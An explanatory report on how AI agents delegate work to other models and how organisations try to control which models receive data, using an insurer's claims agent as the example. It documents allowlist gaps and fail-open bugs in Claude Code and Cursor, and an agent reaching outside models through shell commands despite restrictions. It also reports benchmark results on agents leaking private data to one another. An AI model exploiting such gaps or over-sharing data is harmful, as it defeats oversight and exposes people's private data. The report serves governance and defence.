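# Controlling which models an AI agent delegates work to

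## What is delegation between models, and why would anyone need to control it?

Delegation between AI models occurs when one model hands part of its task to another and uses the result to continue. This is now common in software development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the pattern "widely supported in coding agents". Delegating work also involves sending data. To have a report summarised, for example, the first model must send the report to the second. An organisation may have approved, monitored and signed a contract for the first model but know almost nothing about the second.

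An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the loop as repeated planning, acting and observing. The software around the model is the *harness*. The model only produces output such as text, and the harness turns that output into actions, such as opening a file or querying a database. It also returns the results to the model and can start further agents. The *context* is the text and files that a model gets for one request: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. A *delegate* is any model or agent that an agent hands part of its task to, and the *delegation message* is the instructions and data that the agent sends to the delegate.

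Suppose a German insurer runs an agent that prepares claims for decision, using a model that its security and legal staff have approved. A customer submits a claim for a hospital stay. The agent gives the medical report to a *subagent*, a delegate that the same harness starts with separate instructions and context, to summarize. It has a cheaper model write a short script to check the hospital's bill against the policy's limits, and it sends the claim details to an outside supplier's agent for a fraud check. Up to four models have now processed some part of the claim, but the staff approved only one of them.

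### One delegation, step by step

*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 4)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes how delegation works in a toolkit modelled on Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. The medical report would be handled in the same sequence. When the harness starts, it loads a register of available subagents, with each one's name and purpose. When the claim arrives, the claims agent's model splits the work into parts and finds a subagent in the register for summarising medical documents. It then writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that the harness treats as a request for action, which names the subagent and describes the task. The harness looks up the subagent's configuration, determines which model it will run on, and sends that model a request. The subagent works through the report in its own context and returns only its findings, without the intermediate steps.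 The claims agent then uses those findings in its assessment.

The model decides whether to delegate and writes the request, while the harness routes it by rules that vary between products. A Claude Code user can name the subagent to use, but the agent still writes the task text, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes an agent for his company's staff whose delegation tool takes three inputs: the subagent's name, the prompt and a set of files. The parent agent fills in all three, so it also decides which documents the subagent can open.

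The delegate can also receive information beyond the message. In Claude Code, a new subagent usually starts with the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state, but normally without the conversation history or the files the main agent has read. It can use its tools to read more. A one-line message asking for a summary of the medical report in a certain folder contains no medical data, but the delegate still ends up with the whole report. The delegate may also delegate work itself, and by default Anthropic allows subagents up to three layers below the main conversation.

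### Four routes to a second model

The claims agent delegates the medical report in the simplest way, to a subagent in the same harness. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it, so often only the context changes. A variant called a fork starts with the entire conversation, which suits tasks that need too much background to explain again. If the claims agent forked itself to summarise the report, the copy would also have the bill, the customer's letters and anything else the agent had read in that conversation.

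A model can also call another model as a tool, much as it would call a calculator, and the insurer's coding job works this way. In Pydantic's *Multi-agent Applications*, the manual for a toolkit for building agents, the parent agent takes back control when the delegate finishes. In the manual's sample program, an agent running on an OpenAI model calls a Google model to write jokes, and switching companies only requires a different model name in the code. Anthropic sells a ready-made version in which a cheaper model gets advice from a stronger one. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that the calling model sends an empty input and Anthropic's server gives the advisor the full transcript, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns and tool results. The calling model therefore controls when the advisor is called but not what it receives. When Claude Opus 5 is the advisor, its advice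 comes back encrypted, so the customer's software can pass it along but cannot read it. Opus 4.8 returns its advice as plain text.

When a vendor reroutes a request, the agent sends it to one model and another answers, with no delegation message. Engineers use the term *fallback* for automatic rerouting to another model, host or region when the first cannot or will not serve the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated safety checks that move certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and AI development to a less capable model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger the switch. Toxicology is among the sensitive areas for Opus 5.5. Anthropic exempts everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, but it is still working to reduce false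 alarms, and a report on a poisoning might trigger one. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is on by default, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. On the programming interface (API), which an insurer's own software would use, the switch happens only if the customer sets it up.

The fraud check goes outside the insurer, to a supplier's agent. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, standardizes such handoffs. The insurer's agent is the client and the supplier's is the remote agent, which publishes an "agent card" with its name, address, skills and login requirements. The client sends a message containing text, files or structured data, and the remote agent sends back results. The protocol treats the remote agent as "opaque", meaning the client doesn't need to know its internal workings, memory or tools. This helps the supplier protect its methods, but it also lets the supplier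 change the model behind its agent, or delegate the work further, without having to disclose this in the exchange.

Handoffs of this last kind are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding agents already start workers for subtasks. The example insurer's fraud check is therefore a little ahead of common practice, while its coding job is quite typical.

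### Developer, host and provider

Knowing which model did the work is not enough to know which companies received the data. The *developer* trained the model, the *host* operates the machines it runs on, and the *provider* sells access to it. One company can fill all three roles, or a different company can fill each.

The choice of provider can also affect which model does the delegated work. The insurer could buy access to Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the advisor in Claude Code worked only through Anthropic's own API. When the main conversation in Claude Code runs on Fable, a tier above Opus, the built-in subagent for searching files, called Explore, runs on Opus for customers who connect directly to Anthropic but stays on Fable for those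 who come through Bedrock. OpenRouter, a reseller, offers an advisor tool that lets a model consult any other model in OpenRouter's catalogue, so a contract with OpenRouter does not by itself determine who developed or hosts the delegate.

### Why agents delegate

Long conversations make models less reliable. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes "context pollution", where test logs and other irrelevant output bury useful information, from "context rot", where performance declines as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A subagent keeps that output in its own context and returns a summary. Subagents can also work on independent tasks in parallel, which saves time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegating when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. It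 advises against delegating small tasks or sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one.

Cost can be a reason to delegate, but delegation doesn't always save money. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheap model that does the whole task and consults an expensive one only on decisions it cannot reasonably settle. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens (fragments of words), so the expensive model writes little. But OpenAI warns that subagents use more tokens than a single agent on a comparable job, because each does its own reading and tool work. The insurer saves money only if the difference in price outweighs the cost of the repeated work.

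A delegate may also have something the first model lacks, such as narrower instructions and a few suitable tools, or a supplier's experience of fraud at other insurers. People also hope that subagents with less access make a system more secure. Larson grants that they add friction but doubts that the result is "meaningfully better".

Delegation can also help oversight when the second model checks the first. Anthropic recommends using a fresh subagent to review finished work because it does not inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the work. But a second copy of the same model has the same training, and Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents come from one specification, the same flaw can appear in all of them. A reviewer from another developer is more likely to make different mistakes. OpenAI made such a reviewer easy to use on 31 March 2026, when it published a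 plugin that runs Codex inside Claude Code, a competitor's product. The plugin's commands include an "adversarial review" that challenges design decisions (Vaughan, 2026, *codex-plugin-cc*).

So choosing a more independent reviewer makes it more likely that the work under review goes to another company. Banning outside models would keep the insurer's code and claims in-house, but the insurer would lose a useful check. Approving specific reviewers for specific material seems better, but it only works if the insurer can tell which model actually receives the request.

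### What an unapproved delegate undermines

The first problem with delegation is that it makes monitoring harder. The insurer may route its traffic through a *gateway*, a server that lets an organisation log, block or redirect the requests it sends to models. An advisor call takes place on Anthropic's servers, inside a single request. The response includes the advisor model's name and token count, but if the advice comes back encrypted, the insurer's log will not contain it in readable form. The supplier's agent makes its own requests from its own network, where the insurer has no gateway.

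Delegation also complicates data protection. The insurer's contract with its provider may set how long the provider keeps a medical report and whether anyone may train a model on it, but those terms do not automatically bind a delegate from another provider. *Data loss prevention* (DLP) is software that inspects outgoing content for sensitive data and logs, warns or blocks. *Data residency* is a requirement or promise that data stays in a named place for storage, and sometimes for processing as well. Both are harder to apply when nobody knows in advance where the data will go. Delegation can also move a lot of data. In the tightly scoped customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues learned about, the first agent passes on the entire original context. They count this as an advantage because it leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents, but it is a drawback when the context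 includes a medical file.

Some companies already restrict which AI models their employees use in order to protect data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying reporting by The Information in September 2026, describes firms that limit which models employees may use and for which tasks. They were responding to a change in June that allowed Anthropic to retain customer data from Fable, which the company says it does to check for misuse. Barring Fable from confidential work does little to protect a firm's data if an agent can still delegate that work to a subagent running on Fable.

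Delegation also makes accountability harder. If the summary of the medical report omits a complication and the insurer wrongly refuses the claim, someone has to find out whether the subagent dropped it, the delegation message did not call for it, or the claims agent ignored it. Reid and colleagues call this attribution, and point out that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of delegation, depending on how the organisation designed its logs. They pair it with authorisation, the principle that a delegate should act under a mandate from someone, generally with a subset of its parent's permissions. A model that nobody at the insurer chose has no clear mandate, and nobody there has tested whether it is fit to read medical reports.

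Reid and colleagues' concerns include agents that evade monitoring, but these problems ordinarily come from defaults and convenience. OpenAI's *Codex plugin for Claude Code* (2026) is for users "who want an easy way to start using Codex". According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent whose definition named no model ran on Sonnet in October 2025; today it normally runs on the model of the conversation that started it. The Explore subagent always ran on Haiku, a faster and cheaper model, until version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, when it began to follow the main conversation's model, according to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation. An insurer that had approved only Haiku for searching its files could have had another model reading them after a routine update.

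## Who picks the delegate, and do an organisation's model rules reach that choice?

The vendor can pick the delegate, as Anthropic did when it changed which model its search subagent ran on. A customer such as an insurer might have thought that choice was its own. A developer may also have written a model's name into a file months earlier, an administrator may have set a policy, or the agent may name a model in the middle of a task. Products differ in whose choice takes precedence, and in whether the chosen model must be on the organisation's *model allowlist*, the list of models that staff and agents may use.

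### How Claude Code settles on a model

When an agent in Claude Code starts a subagent, the harness checks four places in order and uses the first model it finds, according to Anthropic. It checks the agent's request, which may name a model, then the `model` field in the subagent's definition, then a setting on the machine that gives a default for all subagents. If none of these names a model, the subagent inherits the model of the conversation that directly started it. For example, if a conversation on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, any subagent that the reviewer starts also runs on Haiku by default.

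This order puts the agent's choice above the developer's. Suppose the insurer's developers set the subagent for medical summaries to Haiku, because security staff approved Haiku for that job. If the claims agent asks for Opus when it starts the subagent, the subagent runs on Opus. The `model` field is only a default, so the developers can't rely on it as a limit. Since version 2.1.257, they can add a second setting that makes the harness run subagents on one model, regardless of the agent's request or the definition. Even with that setting, a fork, which copies the whole conversation, stays on its parent's model.

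Definitions often name a model by an alias such as `opus` or `sonnet`, and Anthropic changes which version each alias refers to over time. In Anthropic's *Model configuration*, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 for customers who connect directly to Anthropic and Sonnet 4.5 for those who use Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Two offices of one company could therefore get different models from the same definition file. However, a subagent whose alias names the same model family as its parent uses the parent's version. If the main conversation runs on Opus 4.7, for example, a subagent set to `opus` also runs on 4.7, not the newest Opus.

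The model an alias refers to changes often. After 10 June 2026, seven releases of Claude Code changed what an alias referred to, and on 9 November Anthropic (2026) made the new Fable 5.2 its default Fable model. An organisation that approves "Sonnet" or "Fable" has approved a product line whose models Anthropic chooses.

### What the Claude Code allowlist covers

Administrators restrict models in Claude Code with the `availableModels` setting. An entry can be a whole model family, the beginning of a version name or a full name. Listing the beginning of a version name, such as `claude-fable-5`, permits Fable 5 but also Fable 5.1 and any later release whose name starts the same way. An insurer that used this entry after vetting only Fable 5 would have allowed those later releases without vetting them. Since version 2.1.283, administrators can require an exact match or ban individual models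 by name. Older versions of Claude Code ignore both settings, so Anthropic advises administrators to set a minimum version as well.

The list now applies almost everywhere that someone can name a model, including subagent definitions, the agent's own requests and the advisor. Until Anthropic released *v2.1.172* on 10 June 2026, a fault left the list unapplied to the advisor and to models chosen for subagents, so subagents could run on a model that an administrator had left off the list. The same release allowed subagents to start their own subagents, at that time up to five levels deep, so there would be many more model choices to check. In another June release, Anthropic stopped users from redirecting a permitted alias to a forbidden model by changing a setting on their own machines.

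The `availableModels` list also used to leave the default model unrestricted, because it applied only to models that someone requested by name. Each type of account has a default, which is now Opus 5.5 for most customers. A user limited to Sonnet and Haiku could choose "Default" from the menu and get Opus, and any subagent that inherited its model would get Opus too. Anthropic's *v2.1.175*, released on 12 June, added a second setting, `enforceAvailableModels`. When this is on, the first permitted model replaces a default that is outside the list. The release also stopped users from adding models to an administrator's list through their own settings files.

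Administrators have to turn the second setting on. An empty list blocks every model that a user names but does not affect the default, whether the second setting is on or off. If the list has entries but none of them is currently available, Claude Code skips enforcement and shows a warning only in debugging mode. Both settings can also have no effect even when an administrator has installed them correctly in a file on each machine, because by default Claude Code reads only the highest-ranked source of policy. It ignores the file once the company's online admin console delivers any settings.

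A user who types a forbidden model's name during a session gets an error, but if the request is for a subagent, the harness substitutes another model and carries on. It tries the newest permitted version of the same family, where the provider supports that, then the machine's default for subagents, then the parent's model. Anthropic promises a warning about the substitution only in interactive sessions. The insurer's claims agent runs unattended, so the insurer might not learn that a subagent had used a different permitted model from the one its developers had tested on medical reports.

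Claude Code also drops any automatic fallback that the list forbids. Users can name up to three of these backup models for when the first is overloaded or unavailable. Since version 2.1.247, subagents use them too. The backups are easy to overlook because Claude Code's status screen does not show them, and the first visible sign of them is a notice that Claude Code has switched models.

The safety checks reroute sensitive requests to preset models. A request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5 if it is flagged for biology and to Opus 4.8 if it is flagged for cybersecurity. If the insurer's list permits Opus 5.5 but not Opus 5, and a report on a poisoning sets off the biology check, Claude Code will not switch models. The subagent fails, and the claims agent receives the error and decides what to do about the missing summary. An insurer that wants those summaries has to vet the fallback models as well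 as the main one.

Anthropic documents one request that can bypass the list. In automatic mode, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. If the list excludes the usual classifier, a session on Fable uses an Opus model instead, and outside Anthropic's own API, Claude Code picks that Opus model without checking the list. Shell commands leave a larger gap. Anthropic warns that an agent allowed to run them can reach any web address with ordinary download programs, even if the administrator has turned off its web tool. With a working account key, the agent could send a file to another company's model that way, and only a control on the network would stop it.

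### Which sessions the rules reach

Anthropic gives administrators two ways to control models. On Enterprise plans they can switch models off in the admin console, for everyone or by role, and Anthropic's servers enforce the choice. They can also write an `availableModels` list and deliver it through the console or as a file on each machine.

The console's switches and the settings it delivers don't apply to sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. Customers of those services need the file, or a gateway that delivers the same settings. A company that moves its coding agents from Anthropic to Bedrock loses its console restrictions unless it installs the file or uses such a gateway.

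Console restrictions may not cover unattended agents, even on Anthropic's own API. The console's switches apply to people, whether they sign in or use personal keys, but not to service keys that belong to the organisation as a whole. Settings delivered through the console don't reach machines that log in with API keys. An insurer would probably run its claims agent on such credentials, leaving the agent that handles the most sensitive documents unrestricted. A settings file on the server would fix that, but a file on an employee's laptop has no effect on cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines by default.

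Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether file-based model settings apply to Claude Code in the desktop app. *Manage model access for your organization* excludes it from those settings, while *Model configuration* lists local desktop sessions among those that enforce them. Administrators can check by trying a forbidden model there. They cannot disable Haiku in the console, because Anthropic keeps it available so that every member has a model to use. An organisation that wants to block Haiku has to exclude it through `availableModels`.

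### Cursor: one product, two ways to fail

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. Its maker sells access to other companies' models and to its own line, Composer. When it launched Composer 2, it did not name the base model. Through 2026, customers complained on Cursor's support forum that their subagents ran on Composer regardless of which model they had picked.

Staff replied that this was policy on some plans. In *Cursor subagent default model*, a staff member explained that the built-in subagents always use Composer on the free plan and on older plans that charge by the request. Customers can avoid this by turning on Max Mode, which costs more. A reply in *Subagent does not respect model* said the purpose is to control costs. The customer in that thread had chosen GPT-5.5 for a subagent, and the editor had accepted the choice without warning that Composer would do the work. Customers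 may not be able to tell from the bill either, because Cursor does not charge for these subagents on older enterprise plans and so no request for them appears, as staff told a customer in *Model inheritance discrepancy in sub-agent*.

It is irritating when a vendor overrides a user's preference, but this breaks no rule if the organisation permits Composer, which some did not. In *Cursor subagents no longer available?*, Napoleone_Piani reported that all subagents had stopped working that day, with every model. Staff explained that Cursor was forcing the team's subagents onto Composer, and that it removed subagents altogether if an administrator had blocked Composer. The customer confirmed that this seemed to be the cause. The team could restore subagents by paying for Max Mode or unblocking Composer.

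An enterprise customer on a later version reported the reverse, that subagents kept running on Composer against the customer's wishes. In *Prohibition of Composer 2 for Sub-agents*, a staff member called the enterprise case a possible bug and wrote that "Allowlist and parameter restrictions are not applied to built-in subagent requests."

The first team's control *failed closed*, meaning that the work stopped when Cursor could not satisfy the rule. The fault that staff described in the later thread makes a control *fail open*, so the work continues as if the rule did not exist. Failing closed is safer for confidential data, and people notice it sooner. Napoleone_Piani noticed the missing subagents within a day, because a missing feature is hard to overlook. People find out by accident that a control has failed open, when the output is poor or a charge looks wrong. In *Subagents can still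 use disabled models*, chenjay had switched off every model except Composer 2.5, then found a charge in the usage history for a review subagent that had used Opus 4.8.

Some of these complaints involve settings that are not allowlists. In *Subagent Model Out of Allow List*, Anudorannador reported a subagent running on a model missing from the user's list. Staff replied that the on-off switches in Cursor's settings are "a personal filter, not an access restriction". The switches only change which models appear in the menu, while a binding list is an Enterprise feature. Someone who relies on the switches alone is not restricting which models subagents can use, and may see nothing on the screen that reveals the mistake.

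Cursor has fixed only part of this. Version 3.3 added a setting for the model of the Explore subagent, which searches code. In about August 2026, staff told uygnil in *How do i change the "general purpose" subagent model?* that the general-purpose subagent did not have such a setting yet. The parent agent can also override the Explore setting by specifying a model. In *Wrong subagent model chosen automatically*, a user had set Composer 2.5 but got GPT-5.6 Sol because the parent, running on Grok, had specified it. Staff also logged a bug in *Nested subagents don't inherit model in MAX mode*, in which subagents of subagents did not use their configured model.

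None of these threads records a fix for the allowlist fault, and an enterprise customer was still complaining of unwanted subagents on a build dated 7 July 2026. These are support replies about individual accounts, and they don't entirely agree. According to one, Cursor should not force Composer on Enterprise customers, but according to another, it does so for Enterprise teams that pay per request. The pricing plan probably explains the difference. Staff recommend a reliable but blunt remedy, which is a small script that stops any built-in subagent from starting. Customers can then define their own subagents and name a model for each.

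### New models on by default

An administrator can also lose control of a list by leaving it alone. Administrators of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several developers, used to switch on each new model themselves. Since 26 August 2026, under GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, any model that reaches general availability is on unless the organisation has opted out. GitHub gave 28 days' notice and kept every explicit choice, including decisions to disable a model, but it switched on the models that nobody had configured.

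The change turned the allowlist of any organisation that had treated "not configured" as "not approved" into a list of exceptions. This suits companies whose staff want new models at once and whose administrators don't get round to changing the settings. It suits an insurer less well, because the insurer now has to vet a model before its release or not at all. Regardless of the setting, GitHub held back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models outside its data retention agreement, such as Fable 5. Those exclusions are sensible, but GitHub chose them, and an insurer may care about other things, such as whether anyone has tested the model on German medical reports.

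GitHub also offers to choose the model for customers. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent supports auto model selection* (2026) describes an "Auto" option in which Copilot selects a model based on performance and system health. Customers who use it get 10% off the usual rate and are exempt from weekly limits.

Automatic selection can still be limited to a list of allowed models. Replit's *Enterprise model controls* describes a similar router that chooses only among models the organisation has authorised. A company default is a much weaker control. Salesforce's agent platform lets an administrator set a model for all agents, but a setting inside a subagent overrides it, according to *Configure Models in Agent Script*. Before relying on any of these features, an administrator needs to know whether it restricts the choice of model or only sets a default.

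### Choosing a model across a protocol

All these rules operate inside one vendor's product. When one product delegates to another, the delegation passes through a protocol, and whoever holds the account with the model's provider generally chooses the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. A program called the server offers the tools, and a client in the agent's harness usually sends it requests. A feature called sampling reverses this by letting the server request that the client run a prompt through a model and return the text, perhaps to classify a document before filing it. Under the November 2025 specification, the server may suggest model names and rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1. The client makes the final choice and may replace a suggested model with a comparable one from another company.

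If a hospital's records server sent such a request to the insurer, the insurer's harness would pick the model and could restrict the choice to the allowlist. If the insurer ran the server and the hospital's agent connected to it, the hospital's software would pick which model received the insurer's prompt. A server with its own account at a model provider doesn't need sampling. It can pass whatever it received in a tool call to any model and return the answer as an ordinary tool result.

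The insurer's fraud check is much like that last case. The supplier's software sends the claim to whatever model it uses, on the supplier's account, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets it keep that model hidden. The insurer could put "use only Claude" in its message, but the protocol doesn't oblige the supplier's agent to comply. A supplier could advertise a choice of model as part of its service, or promise one by contract, but the insurer would then have to trust the supplier to honour it.

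### The insurer's list at work

Suppose the insurer builds its claims agent on Claude Code's developer kit. The insurer permits only two models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, turns on enforcement for the default, and installs the settings as a file on its servers.

The list governs the medical summary. If the agent or the subagent's definition names a model that isn't on the list, the harness substitutes one that is. If someone moves the agent to Bedrock, the file still applies, provided its entries match the names Bedrock uses. Claude Code does not strip Amazon's prefixes before comparing names, so an administrator has to list the full Bedrock name or map it to Anthropic's.

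Whether the list covers the coding job depends on how the developers built it. If the cheaper model runs as a Claude Code subagent, the list applies as before. If they wrote a tool that calls a model directly, as Pydantic's manual describes, the model's name is set in the insurer's own code and Claude Code never checks it. The insurer would then need to review that code or use a gateway that refuses unlisted models. The two versions of the tool would look much alike to the claims agent.

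For the fraud check, the allowlist controls only which of the insurer's models writes the message to the supplier, not what reads the claim at the supplier's end. Even a perfectly enforced allowlist therefore covers one of the three delegations for certain, a second only if the developers built it a particular way, and the third not at all. The insurer could still forbid its agent to contact suppliers, but it would have to set that rule elsewhere because the rule concerns tools and connections.

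### What strict lists cost

A strict model rule can be expensive when it forbids the vendor's cheap option. A Cursor customer in *Subagent always use composer 1* reported that a subagent in Max Mode used 86 requests, where ordinary work with Sonnet would have taken 2. This is one person's figure, and the gap may be smaller for most jobs. Napoleone_Piani's team had to choose between paying for Max Mode, accepting Composer and doing without subagents.

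Quality can also suffer. A list of exact versions keeps out improvements until someone approves them. With seven alias changes in under six months, a careful organisation would review Anthropic's models more than once a month. Some delegates also need abilities that the permitted models lack. Cursor's staff warned Anudorannador that Cursor's web-browsing subagent may not start if the customer forces it onto an unsuitable model.

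People who have to work under the list may try to get round it. In *Prohibition of Composer 2 for Sub-agents*, the customer wrote of having already altered Cursor's code to get round bugs, and later of having to switch to Codex or Claude Code. The customer who opened *Cursor subagent default model* also planned to go back to Claude Code. Both were objecting to a vendor's choice rather than an employer's, and a few angry posts can't show how common such behaviour is. Still, an employee whose permitted model does poor work has the same options, and can also use a personal account on a phone. A claim pasted into that account is less well protected than one sent to an approved vendor's unlisted subagent.

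This risk depends on who is using the list. The claims agent can't get around it by using another model on a phone, and the insurer can decide what happens after a refusal, such as passing the report to a human assessor. For unattended agents that handle medical data, a short list of exact versions seems worth the extra reviews, provided it includes vetted fallbacks and the agent stops when no listed model is available. Programmers working on code without customer data can easily use models outside the list, so it is probably wiser to permit whole model families and ban only the few that raise real objections.

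## How much data do agents pass on when they delegate?

A model allowlist can control which model reads the insurer's medical reports, but it doesn't limit how much of a claim that model receives. A subagent that summarises a hospital report needs the diagnosis, treatment and dates, but not the policyholder's bank details or a note about an earlier claim for depression. Leaving out those details is an example of *data minimisation*, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Researchers test for this by inventing a file of private data, deciding which fields a task needs, and counting how often an agent passes on anything else.

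### The AgentLeak experiment

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task has a "vault" of invented private fields, typically 29. The agent may pass on only the allowed set, typically three fields that the task requires. Two specialists rated every field, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task at least probably required it. An agent that schedules appointments, for example, may pass on a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

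The researchers ran the tasks on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In each run the model did the task twice, once alone and once as a pair of agents in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. The researchers recorded the final answer, the messages between the two agents and the memory they shared. They discarded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, which left 4,979.

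A three-stage detector then searched these records for private fields. The first stage looked for unique marker strings that the researchers had planted in the vault, and the second looked for recognisable formats such as card numbers. In the third, a small language model checked whether a passage conveyed a private fact in other words, such as by mentioning diabetes treatment instead of giving a diagnostic code. That stage accounted for 82% of the leaks. On a test set of 1,000 passages, the whole detector caught 93% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages.

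| Where a private field appeared that the task did not need | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent working alone | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

With two agents, the final answers leaked less data, but the system as a whole leaked more. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that delegation may not be why the final answers leaked less, because the coordinator also had a more structured prompt. Messages between agents leaked data in 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large and 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Healthcare had the highest rate of the four fields, at 87.1%.

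Half the tasks contained no attack, and in those the messages leaked 69.3% of the time, slightly more than under the strongest attacks (66.3%). A smaller test of four agent toolkits found leak rates of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the lower rates to the absence of attacks in the smaller test, but the 69.3% rate in attack-free tasks rules that out. Something else about the tasks or the set-up must have mattered, so the 68.8% figure is probably a poor guide to how often any particular company's agents will leak data.

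### What an audit of final answers misses

Someone who checked only the final answers would have passed 2,076 runs in which the agents leaked private data to each other or into memory. The paper's abstract says that such audits "miss 41.7% of violations", and Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, repeat the figure in that form. But 41.7% is a share of all runs, including the many in which nothing leaked. The share of leaking runs is higher:

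- Runs with a leak anywhere: 68.9% of 4,979, or about 3,431.
- Runs with a clean final answer and a leak elsewhere: 2,076.
- As a share of all runs: 2,076 ÷ 4,979 = 41.7%.
- As a share of leaking runs: 2,076 ÷ 3,431 = 60.5%.

An audit of final answers would therefore miss about three in five of the runs that leaked. This matters to the insurer, whose staff read the finished assessment of a claim and seldom see the messages that produced it. In healthcare, 62.4% of all runs had a clean answer but a hidden leak.

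### When is sharing between agents a leak?

The benchmark counts unnecessary sharing between two agents in the same system as a leak, which can reasonably be questioned. If the claims agent and its subagent run on the same model, from the same provider, under the same contract, the provider already had the whole medical report when the claims agent read it. Sending the subagent a few unnecessary fields doesn't expose the data to another company. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a leak. Its formal definition exempts the allowed fields, but a table of definitions describes all the data in the vault as unauthorised for internal transfer.

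El Yagoubi and colleagues defend their definition by distinguishing a breach of the minimisation principle from an increase in risk and from a disclosure to someone who should not have the data. They say they measure the breach, which can lead to the other two because every extra copy may end up in a log or reach a compromised agent. They accept that an organisation which fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may decide to tolerate the extra sharing.

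That defence is fairly weak for a subagent on the same model and strong for a delegate run by another company. When the insurer asks its outside supplier for a fraud check, every unnecessary field goes to a company that did not have it before, and the supplier's agent may then pass it on. Reid and colleagues point out that a receiving agent cannot tell what the sender included deliberately from what it should have removed. A reviewer from a second developer is a similar case, even if it runs on the same programmer's laptop.

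*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents give each tool only the private facts it needs. For each of 2,150 office workflows, the researchers marked which tools needed which facts. A phone number may be necessary for sending a notification, for instance, but not for a note on a payment. The test involved no attacker. The nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work in the workflows that the researchers wrote from scratch. They also disclosed private facts that the recipient didn't need, doing so in about 35% of the possible cases in handoffs to another team and 51% in tickets.

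Agents repeatedly passed on unnecessary data in free-text boxes. A payment form has a field for the amount but nowhere to mention a diagnosis, while a ticket has a description box that agents tend to fill. Delegation messages are also mostly free text, so they may have the same problem.

### Do models tell agents more than they tell people?

A model might be more careless with another agent than with a person, because developers train models largely on conversations with people. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), from the AgentLeak team, tested this on four models. Each model received a file of invented private data, a policy on its use and a request for information. The researchers changed one sentence, which described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an automated agent. They also varied whether the reply was in plain text or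 JSON, a format that labels each piece of data. Three models did 222 tasks and the fourth did 200, producing 3,464 replies in total.

In plain text, 83.3% of replies leaked private data when the recipient was a person and 94.8% when it was an agent. In JSON, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%. The rates are high because the requests asked for private data, some with adversarial wording. A test without such wording produced leaks in 12% of replies.

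The paper's headline result is that leakage rises by "up to 23 percentage points" when the recipient is an agent. That figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B, where leakage rose from 68% to 91%. In a follow-up on Llama with an extra control, however, the effect was not statistically significant, and the paper describes it as unconfirmed for that model.

The control was a human software engineer. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 private fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Both increases over the ordinary person were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not. Models therefore seem to become less careful when the recipient sounds technical, which is a more modest claim than the one in the paper's title. The distinction matters little to the insurer, since every delegate sounds technical. The study is small and covers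 older models. It also uses AgentLeak's task generator and detector, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

### Results on newer models

AgentLeak tested models from 2024, and newer ones could plausibly leak less. In October 2026, Ogundoyin and Ikram reran 485 of its tasks with two newer commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and two open ones, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Qwen, between 60.6% and 62.8% of tasks leaked data somewhere, depending on how the researchers connected the agents, compared with 68.9% overall in AgentLeak.

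They also used a stricter measure, which counts a leak only if a private value reaches an agent that is not authorised to see it. They expanded the original pairs into systems of four to ten agents and counted how often a value reached one of the added agents.

| Model | Tasks in which a private value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.3–11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4–23.5% |
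| Qwen3-32B | 35.3–49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1–65.8% |

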